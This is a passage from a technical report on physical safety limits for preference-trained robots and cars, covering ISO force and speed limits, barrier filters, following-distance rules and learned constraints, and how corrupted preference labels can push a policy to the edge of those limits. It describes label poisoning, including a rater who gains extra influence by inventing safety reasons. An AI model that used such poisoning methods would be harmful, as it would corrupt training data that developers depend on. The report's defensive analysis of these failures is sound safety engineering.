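Other attempts to make a model unlearn bad data without retraining have had mixed results. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on an image classifier, under the generous assumption that the developer knew exactly which data were poisoned. One method kept the classifier accurate when removing the effect of 2,500 flipped labels, but not 5,000. Success also varied greatly with the type of attack. Neither paper tested preference-trained robots, so for a car it would be safer to retrain from a clean version and repeat the tests.

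Relabelling requires the original recordings as well as the provenance record. For labels that software derived from takeovers, the developer also needs a link from each label to the event that produced it, since one mistaken takeover may have produced several labels. If the developer has deleted the video to save space or protect people's privacy, new raters have nothing to judge, and the developer can only discard the suspect labels.

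## Physical limits that hold whatever the reward says

Tests can miss a corrupted reward, especially one that affects only a rare manoeuvre. A physical limit works even if nobody finds the corruption. For example, a separate device that keeps a robot arm below 0.25 metres per second does so whether the arm's reward was learned from accurate or false labels.

Suppose the policy proposes action a in state s, and a safety filter φ sends the action φ(s, a) to the motors. If φ returns only actions from a permitted set, the machine takes only those actions, regardless of the policy or the reward used to train it. False labels can change the proposed action but not the permitted set.

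The argument fails if the same corruption reaches the filter. A filter trained on the same ratings as the policy could share the policy's errors, and someone with access to the filter's settings could raise the limit. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, now covers such settings. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition requires a cyber threat assessment and sets rules for configuring safety functions, including verification by checksum.

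Physical limits also still hold after retraining. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) estimates that showing by road testing alone that a car causes no more than one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count. Training on new preference labels changes the policy, so it would restart the count too. But a proof about the filter stays valid as long as the filter, the machine and the assumptions about its surroundings stay the same.

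### Limits on force and speed

The simplest limit is a motor too weak to do much harm. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts robots with such motors in Class I, where the moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, the tool moves at no more than 250 mm per second, and the arm presses with at most 50 newtons (N), about the weight of a 5 kg bag. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that a robot must meet these limits at its maximum capability, without help from any safety function. A corrupted policy therefore can't exceed them. In the pain study behind the standard, 50 N was below the pain threshold for every body area tested.

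Stronger robots belong to Class II and depend on safety functions that monitor speed, force and stopping. One way to meet the reliability requirement for these functions is to show that a function's probability of dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 260 years of continuous operation. The standard also has a reduced-speed mode, in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

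Above that speed, the limit depends on which part of the body the robot might hit. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the pressure at which pain begins. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurance (DGUV), the permitted strain can correspond either to that pain threshold or to the onset of injury, such as a small bruise. The resulting limits appeared in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 standard adopted the specification's methods for contact forces unchanged.

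A controller can limit speed more easily than the force of a future impact, so the specification converts one into the other. It treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The highest safe speed is

v = F / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_robot and m_body are the masses that effectively take part in the impact. Contacts shorter than half a second may reach twice the sustained limit. The table is for a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg. Its body values come from the specification, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

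| Body region | Sustained force limit | Highest speed for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 1.20 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 0.67 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 0.54 m/s |

The face has the lowest sustained limit, at 65 N. The hand and chest have the same force limit, but the robot can knock a light hand aside, which reduces the impact. If the hand is against a table and can't move, the safe speed for a brief impact falls from 1.35 to 0.26 m/s. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification doesn't model this case explicitly, and recommend the stricter calculation for it. They also warn that the specification's standard estimate of a robot's effective mass, half the moving mass plus the payload, is too low in some postures and so allows too much speed.

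### Stopping before contact

Another approach is to stop the robot before it touches anyone. In the robot cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors a warning field with a protective field inside it. The robot slows as a person crosses the warning field and stops if they enter the protective field.

The sensor has to detect people far enough away for the machine to stop in time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the formula from another standard, ISO 13855:

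S = K × T + C

K is the person's assumed speed, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far someone can reach through the sensor's field before being detected. With a light curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. If T is half a second, the curtain must be at least 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.128 = 0.93 m from the machine to protect someone who is walking.

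For a robot that shares its workspace, the distance must also cover the robot's own movement and errors in measuring the positions of the robot and the person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies this to a small arm moving at 0.3 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. For people approaching at 0.8 m/s, the speed used in the paper, the distance is about 0.35 m. At the ISO 13855 walking speed of 1.6 m/s, it would be about 0.53 m.

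Physical limits are harder to set for a walking robot because it may need its learned policy to stop. In the humanoid study, stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride. The robot's designers could only measure the worst case, so they don't claim a certified stopping distance. If new labels change the balancing policy, someone has to measure the stopping time again.

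### Safe following distance for cars

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m/s. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 m

A car that follows another can usually drive closer than this, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turns this idea into a rule. The smallest safe gap is

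d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. The formula already allows for a badly behaved policy, since it assumes that the rear car speeds up as hard as permitted until the response takes effect.

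Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 13.6 m. It rises to 16 m if the front car can brake at 10 m/s², and to 25.7 m if that car can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, because a high B blocks traffic and a low B makes the gap too short for some emergency stops.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake by at least b after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This rule prevents the rear car from hitting the front one, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and the formula leaves enough room at that moment for the required braking to prevent one. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe.

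When cars drive towards each other, the safe gap depends on both stopping distances. Suppose the car passing the cyclist crosses the centre line while a van approaches, both at 50 km/h. If the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the rule assumes only 3 m/s² for the van, which is in its proper lane, a gap under about 70 m is unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for both directions of travel.

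### A barrier filter worked by hand

A following-distance rule lets the policy do as it likes until the gap becomes unsafe, and then demands hard braking. A *control barrier function* restricts the machine more gradually as it nears a limit. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind. The engineer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe, and requires that

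rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the machine may use up its remaining margin. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. If the machine starts in a safe state and such an action always exists, h never falls below zero.

Take a mobile robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. Let d be the distance between them and u the robot's approach speed, so h = d − 0.5. While the person stands still, h shrinks at rate u. With α = 2 per second, the condition becomes

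−u ≥ −2(d − 0.5), or u ≤ 2(d − 0.5)

At 0.8 m, the highest permitted speed is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. If a corrupted policy outputs 1.5 m/s, the filter sends 0.6 m/s to the motors.

| Distance to the person | Highest approach speed | Speed if the policy asks for 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.25 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
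| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

If the policy keeps commanding 1.5 m/s, the margin after t seconds is 0.3 × e^(−2t) meters. After one second the robot is 54 cm from the person, and the distance keeps shrinking toward 50 cm without reaching it.

This result depends on several assumptions. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 10 cm, the robot can come within 40 cm of the person. If the person drifts towards the robot at 0.1 m/s and the filter assumes they are standing still, the robot can end up 45 cm away. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under disturbances, the guarantee holds only for a relaxed version of the original safe set.

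The filter could instead measure the person's speed and subtract it from the limit. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 0.8 m away, the limit becomes 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 1 m/s, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it.

The robot must also be able to brake hard enough to follow the speed limit. To stay exactly on the limit, it needs a deceleration in m/s² equal to twice its speed in m/s, so at 1.5 m/s it must brake at 3 m/s². A robot that can brake at only 2 m/s² can't follow the limit from above 1 m/s. It might still stop in time, but the proof wouldn't cover it. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts between safety and actuator limits, and gives ways to check in advance where a permitted action exists. Its results apply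 to machines with linear dynamics.

Barrier filters also work on real industrial arms. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested two of these filters on a UR10e, a widely used collaborative arm. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a radar sensor checked the person's position. Updating 500 times per second, the filter predicted how close the arm and the person would come if the arm began an emergency stop, and kept that distance above 0.25 m. If the filter found no permitted action, it braked the arm as hard as the motors allowed.

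They compared these filters with the usual rule, which assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. With their values for reaction time and braking, that rule limits the arm to 0.57 m/s when the person is a metre away. In a 15,000-second simulation, the arm completed 41 laps of its task under the usual rule and 994 with the simpler barrier filter. However, the simpler filter often pushed the arm off its path. The second filter kept the arm closer to the path, reducing the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on the real arm.

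### Backup controllers

People may be unable to write down a suitable h for a complicated machine. The filter can instead use a backup controller, a simpler controller that brings the machine to safety. Before each action, the filter simulates taking that action and then switching to the backup. It allows the action only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

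Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 25 m from a stopped van, the backup is to brake at 6 m/s², and the filter checks every half second. The policy's action is to keep going. Driving on for half a second and then braking would take 6.9 m plus 16.1 m, or 23 m in total, so the filter allows it. At the next check the van is 18.1 m away. Driving on for another half second before braking would again take 23 m, so the filter brakes immediately, and the car stops 2 m short of the van.

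The corrupted reward doesn't influence that last decision, but the backup must also be independent of the corrupted data. If the developer had trained the backup on the same false labels, the simulation might show no safe stop when one was available, or the backup might not brake.

### Does a filter cost performance?

A safety filter doesn't have to make a policy worse at its task, though engineers often assume it will. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and run behind the same suitable filter can earn as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety limits.

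The proof requires a *perfect* filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if the machine can still avoid failure forever afterwards. The filter doesn't change safe policies, so the best one remains available. Filtered behaviour is always safe, so it can't earn more reward than the best safe policy. The maximum reward with the filter therefore equals the maximum reward among safe policies.

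The theorem also assumes that training starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the rewards nor the machine's dynamics change over time. The policy reaches the maximum only if the training algorithm converges on the optimum.

The barrier filter in the worked example is stricter than a perfect filter would be. At 0.8 m from a stationary person, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² could approach at √(2 × 2 × 0.3) = 1.1 m/s and still stop in time if it braked immediately. The barrier filter allows only 0.6 m/s. It still keeps the robot at a distance, but the theorem doesn't rule out some loss of performance.

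For a preference-trained machine, "performance" means its score on the learned reward. If false labels have corrupted that reward, the theorem implies that training can produce the policy that scores highest on the corrupted reward within the limits.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a simulated wheeled robot. The standard method for calculating a perfect filter handles at most six continuous state variables, and the robot's observations had more than 40, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. A filter that simulated a fallback maneuver before each action had no safety violations in five training runs per task, because the robot could always stop. A filter that relied on a network's safety estimate had some violations, though fewer than either of the two methods without filters. Policies with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

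### Training behind a robust filter

A perfect filter is harder to approximate when another agent is trying to cause a failure. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Turning Safety into Competence*, 2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which each player tries to cross the other's line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The filter was built first, by training a safety controller against a simulated adversary that tried to make it fail. The playing policy was then trained with the filter in place. During play, the filter checks each proposed movement against the worst action the opponent could take and searches for the nearest movement that its network scores as safe. If the search fails, the safety controller takes over.

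In simulated games between evenly matched roles, the robot avoided safety violations 90% of the time and won 76.5% of its games. In a separate attack-and-defence game against a human, the real robot avoided violations in eight of ten attempts as attacker and nine of ten as defender. Among rivals that also completed their task, the best in each role avoided violations in six attempts as attacker and eight as defender, though it had no filter. Ten attempts per role are too few for a precise rate, but three violations in 20 show that a learned filter can't guarantee safety as a perfect one would.

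Adding the filter only after training worked less well. It made the rival policies safer, but one policy's win rate in the simulated attack-and-defence game fell from 68% to 46%. Wu, Yang and colleagues explain that policies trained without a filter keep producing unsafe movements, so the filter keeps interrupting them. Adding a filter to a finished car or robot is therefore likely to reduce its performance somewhat, which training with the filter from the start might avoid.

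Neither of these studies used corrupted preference labels. The theorem still applies to policies trained on such labels, because its safety claim holds for any policy, but the success rates of imperfect filters may be different for these policies. A corrupted reward might lead a policy to choose actions that would exceed the limits more often, or in situations where the filter's network is inaccurate.

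### What each limit guarantees

| Limit | What it bounds | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Class I robot | The arm's mass, speed and pressing force | The manufacturer measured its maximum capability correctly, and nobody has changed the hardware |
| Contact-speed limit | The force on the body part hit | The masses, stiffness and contact area match the calculation, and the speed monitor works |
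| Protective stop | The distance between a person and the moving machine | The sensor detects the person, who approaches no faster than assumed, and the machine stops within the measured time |
| RSS following distance | Collisions with the car ahead | The car measures distance and speeds correctly, its brakes achieve at least b, and the front car brakes by at most B |
| Barrier filter | The chosen function h, such as distance to a person | The sensors and the model of motion are accurate, and the motors can always carry out a permitted action |
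| Backup controller | Entry into the listed failure states | The simulation covers what could really happen next, and the backup works from there |

The policy remains free to do anything else that its reward favours, as long as the variables in the middle column stay within bounds.

The main advantage of these limits is that none of the conditions in the last column involves labels or rewards. An engineer can test a brake or a laser scanner without knowing how the policy learned. The set of conditions is also fixed and small, far smaller than the number of ways to corrupt a preference data set.

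### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis use a limit of this kind on public roads. Waymo says an "independent onboard validation layer" checks every trajectory its driving model proposes against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". If a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer "acts as a hard backstop".

Unlike a speed limiter or a fixed braking formula, the layer is itself "AI-based", and Waymo mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. Waymo doesn't disclose what data or rewards trained the layer, so lenient ratings could have affected it as well as the Driver and the Critic.

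It is also unclear how independent the layer is. In its other post, Waymo calls the layer "separate and rigorous", but also says that the foundation model behind its driving system produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer in the car uses similar signals, a cyclist that the shared model fails to detect could be missing from both the plan and the check. A layer with its own sensor processing would avoid this, and Waymo may have one, but neither post describes one.

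Neither post gives the minimum clearance from a cyclist, the assumed braking of other vehicles, or the layer's response time. They also don't explain what the car does after the layer rejects a path, or how often the layer rejects one. A policy that often proposes forbidden paths may have learned from a bad reward, so someone approving a similar system should ask for the rejection counts by manoeuvre and software version, along with the limits.

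## Harm that physical limits do not prevent

False preference labels can teach a machine to do harm without exceeding any physical limit, because the limits bound only a few measurable quantities, such as speed and distance. A robot arm that never moves faster than 0.25 m/s can still pour bleach into a drinking glass, and a car that always keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead can still stop in front of an ambulance. The limits can also fail, because most of them depend on sensors and on predictions of motion. Researchers have begun to learn safety limits from human comparisons, which exposes the limits to the same false labels as the reward.

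### Harm within the limits

Suppose corrupted labels have taught a car to brake hard for no reason. It is driving at 50 km/h, and a human driver is following one second (13.9 m) behind. The car brakes at 6 m/s². The human takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard, and hits the car at about 32 km/h. The following-distance rule never restrains the first car, because nothing is ahead of it. The human was driving too close under that rule, but that doesn't prevent the crash.

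Because a perfect filter costs no performance, as Oh and colleagues proved, it also leaves a policy free to pursue a corrupted reward as far as the limits allow. Suppose a filter forbids passing a cyclist at less than one metre, and the rewards are as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

| Action | Correct reward | Corrupted reward | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 0.5 m | −1.0 | 1.0 | No |
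| Pass at 1 m | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Pass at 2 m | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Wait | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |

The corrupted policy passes every cyclist at exactly one metre. It earns 0.9 on the corrupted reward, the most any permitted action can earn, but only 0.2 of a possible 1.0 on the correct reward.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) produced this behaviour in a simulation, although it wasn't a study of false labels. Its method learns a filter from simulated experience and trains the policy with the filter in place. In one task, a point moves along a line and must stay within one unit of the centre, but its reward is highest two units from the centre. The trained policy moved the point towards the edge and braked just in time. It never broke the limit from a starting state where this was avoidable, and it scored −220.6, against −219.4 for the best possible controller.

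An engineer might set one metre as an emergency minimum clearance and expect the car to leave more room almost always. A car trained on a corrupted reward can end up driving at that minimum routinely. The engineer should therefore choose a limit that would be acceptable on every pass, and record how often the car comes close to it.

In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) counted how often simulated robots behind a barrier filter were near a limit. Drones were near one in at most 3% of time steps. Walker and Half-Cheetah, two robots with a speed limit, were near it in 69% and 99% of steps. If a car's share of time steps near a limit jumped after its developer retrained it on new labels, those labels would be worth checking.

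The same study also measured violations of limits that a filter doesn't cover. For a drone following a path in three dimensions, the filter enforced only a minimum altitude, and the trained policies never broke it in 250 ordinary test flights. But they broke limits on speed, tilt and rotation in 12.6% of time steps, while policies trained without a filter broke some limit in 12.2%. Kushwaha and Biron then added a training penalty for breaking any limit. Violations fell to zero, and the task score dropped from 213 to 204.

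One response to the ambulance and bleach examples is to add the missing rules. Waymo's validation layer already checks traffic laws as well as physics, and a kitchen robot could scan a bottle's barcode before pouring. False preference labels can't remove a rule that an engineer has written. But rules work only for harms that someone has thought of and that a sensor can recognise. The penalty in the drone experiment worked because the simulator already had a complete list of limits, and nobody has such a list for a kitchen or a city.

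### When the filter predicts the motion wrongly

A barrier filter must predict how each action will change the machine's position or speed. Kushwaha and Biron's filter learns to do this from recordings, using a Koopman model, which describes the machine's state with many extra features so that its motion becomes approximately linear. The predictions are imperfect, so the filter adds a safety margin. The usual method chooses a margin that covers 95% of the prediction errors in recordings of one policy.

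With that method, the margin covered far fewer errors once a different policy took control. Median coverage on the path-following drone was 31%, and it was as low as 3% for some drone policies. The recorded policy took nearly the same action every time it was in a given state, so the fit couldn't separate the effect of the action from that of the state. In one fitted model, more power to one motor pushed the drone down instead of up.

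Coverage tended to fall as a policy's actions moved away from those in the recordings. This is a particular concern with false labels, because a filter calibrated on recordings of a well-behaved car may be least accurate at predicting the unusual actions of a car trained on such labels. The study didn't corrupt any rewards, so this is an inference.

Adding more random variation to the recorded actions raised median coverage to between 88% and 96% on the drones, but only to 64% on Walker and 53% on Half-Cheetah. Kushwaha and Biron therefore let the filter adjust its margin during training. Half-Cheetah then almost always stayed within its speed limit. Walker still exceeded its limit in 2.4% of steps, compared with 87.9% without a filter. In a later set of tests, about 80% of Walker's episodes contained at least one violation.

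A drone that was 5% heavier than expected broke its altitude limit in every three-dimensional test. Replacing the learned model with the simulator's own physics for a drone of normal weight made no difference, because the motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover. A heavy load or a wet road could similarly leave a car with less braking than its filter assumes.

A filter can also fail because it checks too few steps ahead. In another task, a robot in a corridor had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall, but the filter checked only one step at a time. The filtered robot broke its limits in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for a robot trained with an adjustable penalty and no filter.

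The best response is to test the policy and filter together. Kushwaha and Biron run 300 new episodes with a large margin, then repeat the test with smaller margins until one fails, and use the last margin that passed. A margin passes if at most eight of the 300 episodes are unsafe, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate of unsafe episodes is no higher than 5%. This holds however inaccurate the model is. Of 80 filtered policies, 68 passed, including all those for Walker and Half-Cheetah, and none of the 68 exceeded the 5% rate in a further 200 episodes.

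But Walker's average task score fell from 2,546 to 318 with the approved margins, largely because the robot now moved slowly. A rate of up to 5% would also be far too high if an unsafe episode meant hitting a person. And the result covers only the exact policy tested, so the developer has to repeat the test whenever a change to the labels alters the policy.

FAITH's filter is also a neural network. With it, a humanoid robot with 29 joints stayed out of protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated walks, failing in about two. Without a filter, it did so in 80.4%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless state that approximations and learning errors leave the controller "without formal safety or optimality guarantees". The controller's safety also depends heavily on one training setting. In the task with the moving point, reducing the maximum weight on safety to a quarter of its value cut the share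 of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

They also demonstrated FAITH on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with boxes standing in for a person, but did not measure success rates. The robot scanned its surroundings ten times a second, so its information could be a tenth of a second old even before processing. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm in that time.

The simplest limits avoid most of these difficulties. A robot with motors too weak to injure anyone doesn't have to detect people or predict their movement. A car can't be made that weak, so anyone approving one would need evidence about the sensors, the brakes and the range of loads and road surfaces, as well as the filter's mathematics.

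### Learning the limits from raters

Some limits are hard to write down, such as how close to other traffic feels unsafe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn such a limit from labels for which of two trajectories is safer and whether each is acceptable. Their software uses these labels to fit a cost to each trajectory. The policy then maximises its ordinary reward while keeping its average learned cost below a threshold.

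The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can set this limit too loosely even if every label is correct, because it learns which trajectory is worse but tends to underestimate how bad the worst ones are. On a simulated navigation task with a true cost limit of 20, a policy trained with this fit had an average cost of 27. Li and colleagues' method pushes the cost of unacceptable trajectories further above the threshold, and its policy averaged 18.5. The two cost models were almost equally accurate on comparisons (85% and 87%), so an accuracy check would not have shown which one kept the robot within its limit.

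Li and colleagues then made some of the preference labels wrong. They measured the error in the learned costs as the distance between the distributions of learned and true costs over many trajectories, where zero means the two distributions are identical.

| Wrong labels | Robot navigation: new method | Robot navigation: ordinary fit | Driving: new method | Driving: ordinary fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
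| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

With 30% of labels wrong, the new method's error rose almost fivefold in navigation, to slightly more than the ordinary fit's, and by about 60% in driving. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of a motorway, where lane lines and distances between vehicles mark the boundary of safe behaviour more clearly than anything in an open space.

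The driving result is encouraging but limited. The task was a simplified simulation of a blocked road, and a program supplied the labels. The experiment measured the error in the learned cost, not how many more collisions the error caused. The paper leaves noisy human judgements and adversarial attacks for future work. An attacker would also choose the labels that matter most to corrupt. On an ordinary road, no lane line marks a safe distance for passing a cyclist.

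In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to extract safety rules that many users share even though they want different things. One user may prefer a fast robot and another a slow one, but both dislike it entering a forbidden area. The software first learns a range of skills that reflect different users' preferences. For a new task, a second policy chooses among those skills to maximise a reward that doesn't include safety. If every skill avoids the forbidden area, any combination of them should avoid it too.

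In six simulated tasks, this reduced safety violations to 2% or 3% of their level under the task reward alone. The policies still achieved over 90% of the task score of a method that had the true safety rule. When Lin and Brown flipped labels at random, safety got worse but task performance hardly changed. Using less preference data also harmed safety more than task performance. A developer who judged such a robot by its task performance could therefore miss the damage.

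The method also assumes that all users agree about safety. In the cyclist example, two of the ten raters always chose the close pass to save time. The software might learn a separate skill from such raters, and the second policy would have a reason to choose it whenever it was faster. Coordinated attackers could also try to create such a skill. Lin and Brown didn't test either case.

Asking raters for their reasons can make the limits more specific. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), real users compared clips of a simulated racing car and could say when they had rejected one for safety, for example because the car drove onto the grass. Their reasons improved the aspects of safety they named, but sometimes made other aspects or performance worse.

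A stated safety reason also gives a label more weight. The paper's example weights treat an ordinary preference as 75% certain and one with a safety reason as 100% certain. In a Bradley–Terry fit that starts with no reward gap, the safety label therefore produces twice the initial gradient (0.5 against 0.25). A dishonest rater could gain influence by inventing safety reasons.

Developers can protect against all of this by letting learned limits tighten fixed ones but never loosen them. If physics and traffic law set a minimum clearance of one metre and honest raters raise it to 1.5 metres, false labels could lower it no further than one metre. Using different raters for the limits and the reward also helps. But false labels could still make a limit far too strict, which can also be dangerous.

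### Too tight or too loose

An engineer could prevent some of the harm from needless braking by capping the car's deceleration at 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, however, that would increase the braking distance from 16 m to 32 m, and the car might hit a child it could otherwise have missed. A strict rule against leaving the road could stop a car from steering onto the verge to avoid a crash. Xu and colleagues argue that comfort should come second to safety when a car has to dodge a falling scooter, so a limit set for passenger comfort could block the right manoeuvre.

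Tighter limits can make a filter fail altogether. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, Kushwaha and Biron set the margin to eight times its usual size. No action could then satisfy all the limits at once, and every policy failed the test. The policies they had trained with their main method later passed with no margin.

FAITH's walking tests show that loosening a limit can have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues compared their filter with a simpler barrier filter at four settings of α, where a higher α means a looser limit.

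| Filter | Walks that stayed clear of protected areas | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

Raising α from 1 to 5 improved the task score by less than 0.5% and made failures about 18 times as common. FAITH was as safe as the strictest setting and scored almost as well as the loosest. Much of the tradeoff between safety and performance in this task therefore came from the simpler filter's crude model of the robot.

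Ranking the limits can help when no action satisfies all of them. In a second simulated test, the robot received a strong push. If it couldn't both keep its balance and stay clear of the protected area, FAITH made it fall away from the area. The robot stayed clear in 85% of trials, compared with 22% without a filter. Zhang and colleagues counted a fall as safe if the robot didn't enter the area. A similar ranking could allow a car to leave the road only if every path on the road ended in a collision. A developer should choose the ranking rather than derive it from the preference labels, because the limits are supposed to guard against corrupted labels.

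Switching a filter off when it seems too strict can be worse than never having had one. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, then tested them in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or safety reward | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
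| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Training only behind a filter gave the robot little incentive to learn to avoid obstacles, because the filter corrected its mistakes. With the filter off, it did worse than a robot trained without one. A filter can hide a corrupted policy in the same way, which is another reason to count the actions it rejects.

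The safety reward in CBF-RL penalises the policy whenever the filter corrects it. In the earlier example, the robot is 0.8 m from a person and the policy commands 1.5 m/s when the filter permits 0.6 m/s. The command violates the barrier condition by 0.9, which subtracts 0.9 points from the reward. A second term subtracts up to one more point, depending on the size of the correction. With the constant from the navigation task, this term is 1 − exp(−0.9²/0.5²) = 0.96, so the total penalty is 1.86 before weighting.

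Preference labels don't affect this penalty, because it is calculated from measured distances and speeds. But during training it is weighed against the rest of the reward, so a large enough false advantage could outweigh it. The penalty is a good way to make a policy less dependent on its filter, but it doesn't justify removing the filter. Yang and colleagues ran a real humanoid without a filter, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs, but they give no success rates for those trials and their rewards didn't come from human labels.

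### Which harms the limits cover

In this table, "bounded" means the limit holds whatever the policy has learned, as long as the limit's hardware and settings are intact and its stated assumptions are true. "Partly bounded" means the limit reduces the harm but leaves a known gap.

| Harm | Status | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A Class I arm presses too hard on someone | Bounded | Injury from a sharp tool or a dangerous object in the gripper |
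| A car hits the vehicle it is following | Bounded | A crash if the brakes, road surface or measured distance differ from the assumptions |
| A mobile robot runs into a person | Partly bounded | Contact after a missed detection, an unexpected movement or a wrong prediction |
| A car passes cyclists too closely | Partly bounded | Passing every cyclist at the minimum clearance |
| A machine exceeds a limit learned from raters | Partly bounded | Anything that the fixed limits allow, if false labels have loosened the learned one |
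| A humanoid falls | Partly bounded | A fall onto someone its sensors missed, or damage to the robot |
| A car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind | Not bounded | A crash while the car obeys its own distance rule |
| A car blocks an emergency vehicle | Not bounded | Delay, unless a separate rule covers it and the car recognises the vehicle |
| A robot pours the wrong liquid | Not bounded | Poisoning or burns at a permitted speed and force |
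| A car stays on the road when it should leave it | Not bounded | A crash that the limit itself helps to cause |

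## What safety certification requires

Physical limits don't prevent every harm, so whoever approves a car or robot has to decide how closely to examine how it learned. As of December 2026, no law in force appears to require developers to check preference labels for poisoning before they sell a car or an industrial robot. The article of the EU's AI Act that mentions data poisoning doesn't apply directly to cars, and a July 2026 amendment leaves machinery to a separate regulation. Assessors can still ask for a lot, mainly because newer vehicle rules require manufacturers to argue that the whole driving system is safe.

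### Who can demand what

A binding law applies to everyone who sells the product. *Type approval* is one way to enforce it. A government authority examines a vehicle design, and the manufacturer may sell copies once the design passes. EU countries and Japan use type approval. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes if something goes wrong.

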